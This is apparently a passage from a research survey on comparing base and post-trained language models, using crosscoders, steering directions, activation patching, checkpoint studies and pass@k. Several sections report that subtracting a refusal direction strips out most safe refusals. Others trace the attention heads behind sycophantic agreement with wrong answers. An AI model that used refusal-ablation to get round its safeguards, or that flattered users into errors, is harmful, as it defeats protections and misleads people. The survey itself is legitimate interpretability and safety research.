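In a two-week project, Jacob and Santiago used the same approach to explain individual tokens. They picked a place where the two Gemma 2 2B models made very different predictions, then calculated which feature's direction would bring the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's. In one refusal, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding one feature to the base model's activations raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence between the two models' predictions.

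Another feature suppressed a phrase. Jacob and Santiago built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers, then gave it a greeting that ended with "any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the feature cut this to 2%. Someone looking only for concepts that tuning added could easily miss a feature like this.

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's discards whatever the two models have in common. If a feature of the difference is active, the chat model may have gained something, it may have lost something the base model had, or a shared concept may have become stronger. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at each model's activations separately.

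### Old features in new contexts

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an existing one that tuning made active in new situations. Suppose the base model has a direction for apologies, and the chat model also uses it for questions about bombs. A feature for those questions could look chat-only, even though the base model already had the direction.

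Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that much of fine-tuning changes which of the base model's existing features are active. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and used them to reconstruct the chat models' activations. On the same chat data, the autoencoders left only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the variance unexplained for the chat models than for the base models. At 13% to 17% of tokens, the base and chat models' activations differed considerably, and the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. Even at these tokens, the autoencoders' reconstructions were closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's own activations were.

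They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 of 65,536 base-model features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations reduced its safe answers to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. A direction built from the 64 features that responded most in the base model had much less effect, and only five features were in both sets.

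These results show that existing features can account for much of the tuned model's behavior, but they don't rule out that tuning also created new features. A base model's dictionary has no entry for a new feature, so it could appear only as error or as an odd combination of old features. The 64 features also left 74% of the refusal direction unexplained. The low overlap between active features needs a baseline, since Galichin and colleagues measured it only at tokens they had selected for large differences.

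### Narrow changes and different architectures

Crosscoders do worst when fine-tuning teaches a model one small thing, because the change contributes so little to the overall error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert\left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{original}}\right)-\sum_{j\notin\text{shared}}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{original}}\right)\Big\rVert^2$$

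They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude those from the sum, so only the other features can explain the difference. They also include each model's replies to ordinary prompts, which makes weak differences easier to detect.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. In all ten, adding or subtracting the direction of at least one of the method's top three features controlled the planted behaviour. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on only four or five. When the method compared a model with an identical copy, every feature was about equally strong in both, so it did not report a false difference. But the researchers knew what they had planted when they judged whether a feature matched it. In all ten comparisons, the starting model also had far less to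 change than a base model has before full post-training.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares unrelated models, whose activations may have different lengths. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Adding the Llama feature's direction made Llama assert American superiority. On artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

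This design gives a reserved feature no direction in the other model, so the missing direction is not evidence that the feature is exclusive to one model, and exclusivity needs a separate test. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature to the other model, and asked Claude whether the feature had the same effect in both. A base model and its tuned version already share an architecture, so there is little reason to accept the design's extra false positives when comparing them. The design is more useful for checking whether a feature of the tuned model also appears in other companies' assistants.

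### Moving a direction from one model to the other

Researchers who already have a behaviour in mind can look for the direction that controls it without using a dictionary. They usually find it by subtracting one set of average activations from another, as Maczan did for disclaimers. For truthfulness, one average comes from true statements and the other from false ones.

A direction can also serve as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. Adding the direction to the activations while the model runs is a stronger test, because a change in the answer shows that the later layers respond to it. However, this can push the activations outside their normal range, so a direction that changes the answer may not be the one the model normally relies on.

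Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tried both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, using simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate on the Instruct model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six sets of statements, the gap was at most 3.8 percentage points. The base model's direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did.

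Du and colleagues replaced single activations in the tuned model with the base model's, and this nearly always restored the right answer. Putting the tuned model's activations into the base model often did not. They conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

For refusal, they took the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, removed it from the activations on harmful requests, and added it to the activations on harmless ones. The SFT model in the table is from Tülu 3 and also started from Llama-3.1-8B.

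| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused: normally | Harmful requests refused: direction removed | Harmless requests refused: direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% | 95% | 8% |

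The Instruct model's refusal direction controls its refusals almost completely, but the base model's direction has hardly any effect on them. Kissane and colleagues had already shown that transfer works the other way, using directions from chat models to induce refusals in base models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

This is probably right, but the table is also consistent with a weaker explanation. The base model's direction had little effect on harmful requests even in the base model, which refused only 21% of them to begin with. The averages may therefore have given a poor estimate of whatever produces those refusals, and a poor estimate would transfer badly even if the mechanism were the same. The base direction also made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so it evidently transferred in part.

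### The attention heads behind sycophancy

Comparing individual components avoids the need to estimate a direction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used science questions that the model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the prompt endorsed a wrong answer. The researchers ran both prompts, then copied one attention head's output from the plain run into the run with the opinion. The head's effect is the share of the lost preference for the right answer that this restores:

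$$\bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers, and $\bar\Delta$ is 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that carry the opinion are in layers 0 to 16, before the model retrieves an answer. Using activation patching to copy in the outputs of only the four strongest heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The heads that retrieve the answer come later, and the researchers isolated them with prompts that contained no opinion and had the letters of two options swapped.

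Post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the base model were also among the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model, and the overlap for late heads was nine of ten. Two random lists of ten from the 544 early heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. Post-training also more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads.

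Choosing heads because they are strong in the tuned model exaggerates this increase, since some will have ranked highly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the late heads showed no such increase (average effects of 0.118 and 0.117) and a line fitted to all the early heads also had a slope above 1 (1.33). A more serious problem is that both models received the same wording but only the tuned model received a chat template, which might account for some of the extra strength.

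### Information the model has but does not use

A model may hold the information needed for a judgment and still answer badly, and post-training can change how well it uses that information. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to say whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes did well in every model, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near chance and sometimes below it. When both versions were given the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the model families.

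The probes' success doesn't mean that the models had a concept of AI writing. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well on the chat messages, and a probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI messages as human-written. The activations retained the wording of the texts, and the clues in that wording differed between kinds of text.

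To find out where the answers changed, Laubrock swapped activations between the base model and its SFT checkpoint. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, the open Swiss model, had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations for the text made almost no difference. But giving the SFT model the base model's activations for the question that followed raised its $d'$ to 0.41, and the reverse swap lowered the base model's to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By that depth, the versions differed in how they used the text when processing the question.

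Swapping layers between the base and SFT models showed that the change wasn't confined to the final layers. Apertus scored 0.59 with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model. The opposite combination scored −0.50, worse than either original model. Mixing layers can therefore affect the score in itself, so hybrid scores are better evidence of where a change begins than of how large it is.

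Post-training improved a different judgment, which was whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes perfectly separated true statements from false ones in all six base models, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model had a $d'$ of 0.80 and those of the Apertus base model had a $d'$ of −0.88. After SFT, $d'$ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest value the test allows, for Apertus. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented whether the statements were true but did not use that information correctly when answering.

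The probes don't fully support this conclusion, because they were trained only on negated statements. These are true exactly when the city and country don't belong together, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer, even if the model had ignored the word "not". Laubrock's own check also casts doubt on the conclusion, because a probe trained on ordinary statements got the negated ones backwards in both base models and mostly right after SFT.

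Patching suggests that in OLMo 2 the representation itself changed. Giving the base model the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same patch produced at most 23% at any layer, and the activations after the statement mattered more. Those activations include any information already carried over from the statement, so patching them shows where the difference is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it.

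## Tracing a change to a training stage or its data

If a base model goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), the total change in a score $S$ is a sum of three parts:

$$S(\text{final})-S(\text{base})=[S(\text{SFT})-S(\text{base})]+[S(\text{DPO})-S(\text{SFT})]+[S(\text{final})-S(\text{DPO})]$$

The total change between the base and final models doesn't show which training stage caused it, and opposite changes can cancel out. For Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO raised the score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 16.5 after SFT to 20.7, and that RL then lowered it to 14.1. Without the DPO checkpoint, a researcher would see only a small drop between SFT and the final model.

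Knowing which stage produced a change doesn't identify the cause, because each stage combines a training method, a dataset and a starting model. Testing the checkpoints that developers saved between stages can reveal more, and it takes the least compute because it requires no training. Fine-tuning one base model in several ways takes more compute, but lets researchers change the data and keep everything else fixed. Applying the same fine-tuning to several base models usually takes the most compute, and shows how much of the result depends on the base model.

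### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) is a typical stage-by-stage study. It compares base with SFT, SFT with DPO, and base with DPO in the OLMo-2, OLMoE and Llama 3.1 families.

Karouzos and colleagues used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to find out where in training its answers become less varied. One is the base model, and the rest belong to three lines of training. The Think line starts with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then RL. The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT examples contain no reasoning traces and come from a wider range of sources. The six models in the RL-Zero line each went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

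The researchers tested the models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions, and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical content. The table shows each model's average variety in meaning as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
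| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety in the Think line. In the Instruct row, the SFT figure is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, DPO cut it to 39%, and RL cut it further to 34%.

The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, Instruct's DPO stage increased variety by 21% of the base model's level, and RL then removed 37%. On CRUXEval, where the task is to predict a program's output, DPO removed 63%.

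Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct mainly to the data, since both lines used the same sequence of methods. Imitating only two models may well teach a narrow range of answers. But the lines also differ in other ways, including their starting points. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources of Instruct's replies, while Ettinger and colleagues say they replaced replies from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. Instruct's replies may therefore come from fewer models than Karouzos and colleagues assume.

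The RL stages also differed. Instruct's RL stage used about 172,000 prompts, compared with about 105,000 for Think. It also had easier mathematics and code problems and limited each reply to 8,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Think. Any of these differences might explain why variety rose slightly at Think's RL stage and fell slightly at Instruct's.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it seems, because most RL-Zero models had changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version trained longer on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, and its answers were still as varied as the base model's. But its correct programs differed from each other less than the final Instruct model's (0.071 against 0.091), so much of the remaining variety came from wrong answers.

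### Suppressing the reasoning text

Reasoning before answering might itself narrow the Think models' answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues reran the three Think checkpoints with an empty reasoning section already in place, so that the models answered immediately. They measured only the final answers in both conditions.

The paper reports that variety did not recover on any task, and concludes that the loss is in the weights. Its figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final Think model's score rose by at most 0.046 and sometimes fell. Variety rose on the other three, which are all summarisation tasks.

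| Summarisation task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News in one sentence (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Some of the variety regained without reasoning may come from bad summaries. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, a judge model preferred Think's summary to the reference 97.8% of the time with reasoning and 49.6% without it. Still, for these tasks, it goes too far to conclude that reasoning text plays no part in the loss of variety. The test also can't show whether training on reasoning examples caused the loss, because it changes only what the model writes after training.

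### Why the order of stages matters

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably in part because Think had so little variety left before DPO. The effect of a training stage therefore depends on both the stage and the model it starts from.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this more directly by running RL on a 7B Think model from two starting points, the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint.

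| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |

RL added 4.8 points on AIME 2025 when it followed SFT, but only 1.5 when it followed DPO. On GPQA, it lowered the score by 3.1 points after SFT and raised it by 1.6 after DPO. These figures come from a single run, so the reversal on GPQA may be noise. But they show why a description of RL's effect is incomplete unless it names the stages that came before.

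A stage's benefit can also appear only after a later stage. When Ettinger and colleagues limited the length of preferred replies in Instruct's DPO data, the DPO model scored worse on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics. After RL, however, it became a better model than the version trained without the limit. They suggest that shorter replies helped the model make better use of the 8,000-token limit during RL. Subtracting scores stage by stage would attribute that gain to RL, although a choice about the DPO data made it possible.

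### Fine-tuning one base model several ways

Changing one dataset at a time gives better evidence about the effects of data than comparing finished model lines. While choosing the SFT data for Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 2 on a basic mix of 100,000 examples, with or without one extra dataset. The table shows some of the results. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to score chat replies, and IFEval checks whether replies follow precise instructions.

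| Extra data | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 14.2 | 39.7 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Precise instructions | 7.9 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| WildChat conversations | 6.9 | 32.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

WildChat clearly accounts for the jump on AlpacaEval, since no other addition raised that score above 6.8. The GSM8K results are less intuitive. Examples of following precise instructions helped more than mathematics examples did, perhaps because they taught the model to present its answer in the form the test expected. Someone who saw only the final model's GSM8K score would probably have credited the mathematics data. (An extra dataset may also mean more training, so a good control adds the same amount of ordinary data.)

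Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the training method. Ettinger and colleagues took a Think SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 and trained it further on replies from Qwen3 32B. With SFT, the average fell to 64.5. With DPO, which paired the same replies with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, it rose to 72.9. They suspect that the Qwen3 32B replies were weaker than examples the model had already seen, so imitating them hurt the model, while the contrast with much worse replies still helped. The effect of the data depended on both the method and the model's earlier training.

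### Fine-tuning successive pretraining checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run are base models with the same architecture but different amounts of pretraining. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints. They trained separate copies on 6,000 examples of one task, such as summarising news or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and other copies on Tülu, a general instruction dataset. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning, using prompts with four worked examples.

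The tests fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning did not raise scores on these tests, even at early checkpoints where the base model still did badly. On others, including MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the base model never improved, but fine-tuning raised the score substantially at every checkpoint.

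Later pretraining checkpoints did better on MNLI after fine-tuning, even though the base model's score stayed flat. Sun and Dredze infer that pretraining improved the model in a way that only fine-tuning revealed. Pretraining may instead have made the model quicker to learn the task from examples, without teaching it anything about the task beforehand. Either way, someone who compared the base and fine-tuned models at only one checkpoint would attribute the whole gain to fine-tuning, although its size depended partly on pretraining.

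Fine-tuning on one kind of task could reduce performance on another. Models trained on classification did 61.4% worse, on average, on tasks that required writing, while models trained on writing tasks kept their classification scores. The second result is weak evidence that training on writing is harmless, because the base models scored at chance on classification and their scores had little room to fall.

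The checkpoint experiments cover only one small model. Sun and Dredze also tested the final checkpoint of Llama3-8B, but had no intermediate checkpoints for it. They gave every checkpoint the same number of passes through the data, which might suit some checkpoints better than others.

### Swapping datasets between base models

If two tuned models behave differently, the difference may come from their base models or from their fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these by training each base model on the other's data, a design they call cross-tuning. With base models $A$ and $B$ and datasets 1 and 2, the average effects on a score are

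$$E_{\text{data}}=\tfrac12\big([S(A,1)-S(A,2)]+[S(B,1)-S(B,2)]\big)$$

$$E_{\text{base}}=\tfrac12\big([S(A,1)-S(B,1)]+[S(A,2)-S(B,2)]\big)$$

The study covered 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. A control prompt might ask what share of a budget to allocate, while the matching prompt first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's bias is in the direction people usually show.

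Before fine-tuning, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B had almost no belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo was then tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. On valid arguments, OLMo's bias score moved from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. These before-and-after comparisons made it look as if the two datasets taught opposite biases.

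After the swap, however, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models positive on the two biases where the originals had differed in direction. Across all 32 biases, the models also grouped more clearly by base model than by dataset. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, among others. For model $i$, it compares the average distance to models in the same group, $a_i$, with the average distance to models in the other group, $b_i$:

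$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The average is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT conversations showed the same pattern.

These results are good evidence that the base model mattered more than the choice between these datasets. But the groups overlapped a lot, with a low silhouette of 0.104 and an average distance of 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases. The claim that biases originate mainly in pretraining needs qualifying, because the strongest biases barely appeared until after tuning. The base model seems to have influenced which way a bias would go, and fine-tuning brought it out. OLMo and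 T5 differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that their pretraining text was responsible.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows another way the base model can matter. Its developers applied Olmo 3's post-training data to a base model with a different architecture and stronger pretraining results. The new model kept its advantage on knowledge tests but did worse than Olmo 3 on long reasoning problems such as AIME. The developers expect that adapting the data to the new model would help. Early results also varied with the software used to generate text, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

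### How many training runs are enough?

Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different results. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Itzhak and colleagues trained every combination of base model and dataset with three seeds. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

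Averaging the three runs helped somewhat. The averages correlated with the scores of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are modest partly because of differences between seeds, and partly because the researchers trained adapters instead of the full models and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

There is no fixed number of runs that is always enough, because it depends on how large the difference is compared with the variation between seeds. Suppose that researchers train $n$ models on each of two datasets, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

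$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A standard t-test then gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Runs per dataset | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | $4.3\sigma$ |
| 3 | $2.3\sigma$ |
| 5 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 10 | $0.9\sigma$ |

If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 2 points, three runs per dataset can establish a difference of about 4.5 points. With one run per dataset, researchers cannot estimate $\sigma$, so even a large difference needs outside evidence that refusal rates vary little between seeds. Researchers need to plan for more runs than the table suggests, because the measured difference may be smaller than the true one. For an 80% chance of a significant result, they need about six runs per dataset if the true difference is $2\sigma$ and about 17 if it is $\sigma$.

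Adding test questions makes the score for one trained model more precise, but doesn't show what another training run would have produced. Sun and Dredze estimated the uncertainty from their test questions but not from training, which they say would have taken too much computing. Repeated runs on one dataset only support claims about that dataset. To show that training on conversations in general has some effect, researchers would need to use several different sets of conversations.

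The same problem affects comparisons of released checkpoints, since developers normally publish only one for each stage. In the Olmo 3 diversity study, a 62% loss at SFT is probably far too large to be caused by the choice of seed, but the 4% changes at Think's DPO and RL stages could easily be. Averaging over 15 tasks does little to rule this out, because all 15 results come from the same set of weights.

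## Deciding whether fine-tuning added an ability or drew one out

Tracing a gain to a training stage shows when the gain appeared, but the base model may already have had the ability. Suppose a base model solves 30% of a set of problems and its tuned version solves 60%. The training may have taught the model new methods, or made it more reliably use methods it already had. Which explanation is right depends partly on what we mean by "having" an ability, and researchers have used several definitions.

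### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They reasoned that if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

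To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts and rated LIMA's reply as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Lin and colleagues later added support with URIAL, which needs no training.

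LIMA's thousand fine-tuning examples can't contain most of the facts in its replies, so the model must have learned those facts in pretraining. But its evaluation measured which chat replies people preferred, and a model can write a pleasant reply without being good at mathematics. The evaluation also doesn't show that more training would add nothing.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out a deeper problem, which is that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters have cited as evidence how few examples are needed, how few weights have to change, and how well prompts alone work. Critics have assumed that a model with an ability should reach its best score after very little training. Because the two sides use different standards, they can disagree about the hypothesis even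 when they agree on all the results.

### When more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, are among those critics. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to 7,500 for GSM8K's grade-school mathematics. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

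$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor, though this can't continue once accuracy gets close to 100%.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

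A second experiment shows why LIMA's evaluation could miss this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

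These results rule out the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best score, but they don't show that the later examples taught anything new. Each batch might have made the model slightly more reliable at steps it could already perform some of the time, and accuracy on a single try can't distinguish this from learning something new.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training cutoff and wrote two questions about each, one direct and one that required an extra step. They compared the base model with a copy they had first trained to reason in steps.

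| Model | Direct: before | Direct: after | Extra step: before | Extra step: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Trained to reason | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

Both models learned many of the events from fine-tuning, so post-training can add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning model absorbed new knowledge better, but that model started ahead, and it gained 49 and 28 points, compared with 57 and 25 for the base model. The evidence is stronger that the reasoning model became better at using facts supplied in the prompt. It gained 54 and 44 points on that task, compared with 41 and 22 for the base model.

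### Added content can be harmful

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) partly supports the hypothesis. The researchers fine-tuned base models, mainly Llama-2, with both full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. They then compared next-token predictions using Lin and colleagues' method.

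Fine-tuning with LoRA mostly changed style words and the openings of sentences. In one pair of Llama-2-7B models, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 1.08 and 0.59, and the changes affected all kinds of words. Training with LoRA on up to 326 times as much data made little difference to the quality of the model's answers.

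Full fine-tuning did add content, but often the wrong content. Asked what causes the northern lights, one fully tuned model explained when to see them, using text from a training example about the best places to view them. Another gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest, apparently from examples about a basketball tournament and cryptic crosswords. About 72% of the phrases that experts marked as false or unhelpful in such answers also appeared in the training data. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy than a fully tuned one trained on 326,000.

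Ghosh and colleagues read their results too broadly when they conclude that current instruction tuning doesn't improve knowledge or skills. They used public datasets and the same learning rate for both methods, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat also outperformed all the 7-billion-parameter models they trained. They attribute this to RLHF or to better instruction data, and either explanation would mean that post-training can do more than it did in their experiments.

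### Giving the base model more tries

If a base model can already solve a problem, it should succeed occasionally when it tries many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They draw $n$ answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate how many groups of $k$ answers would include at least one of them:

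$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k=3$, then 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1-56/120\approx0.53$. The score for a test is the average estimate across its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%. After RL, the model solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B.

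| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 52% | 93% |
| RL-trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is much better on a single try, but the base model can still solve both problems, so it overtakes the RL-trained model at seven tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B base models with versions trained by RLVR, using the same sampling settings and prompts, without worked examples. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and passed them at tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, one base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version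 could solve.

The pattern also appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images. However, those tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so they measure what RL added to a tuned model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones. They support this by arguing that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers itself, because it gives them low perplexity. This evidence is weaker, partly because it covers only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely ones. If a 1,000-token answer depends on ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.05 under the base model, those tokens raise the answer's perplexity by only about 3%, but the chance of sampling all ten is about one in ten trillion. The token-swapping experiments showed that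 a few dozen choices per answer can account for a large gain in accuracy.

Distillation, which here means SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many tries both models got. Yue and colleagues infer that the distilled model had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

### Lucky guesses, huge budgets and short training

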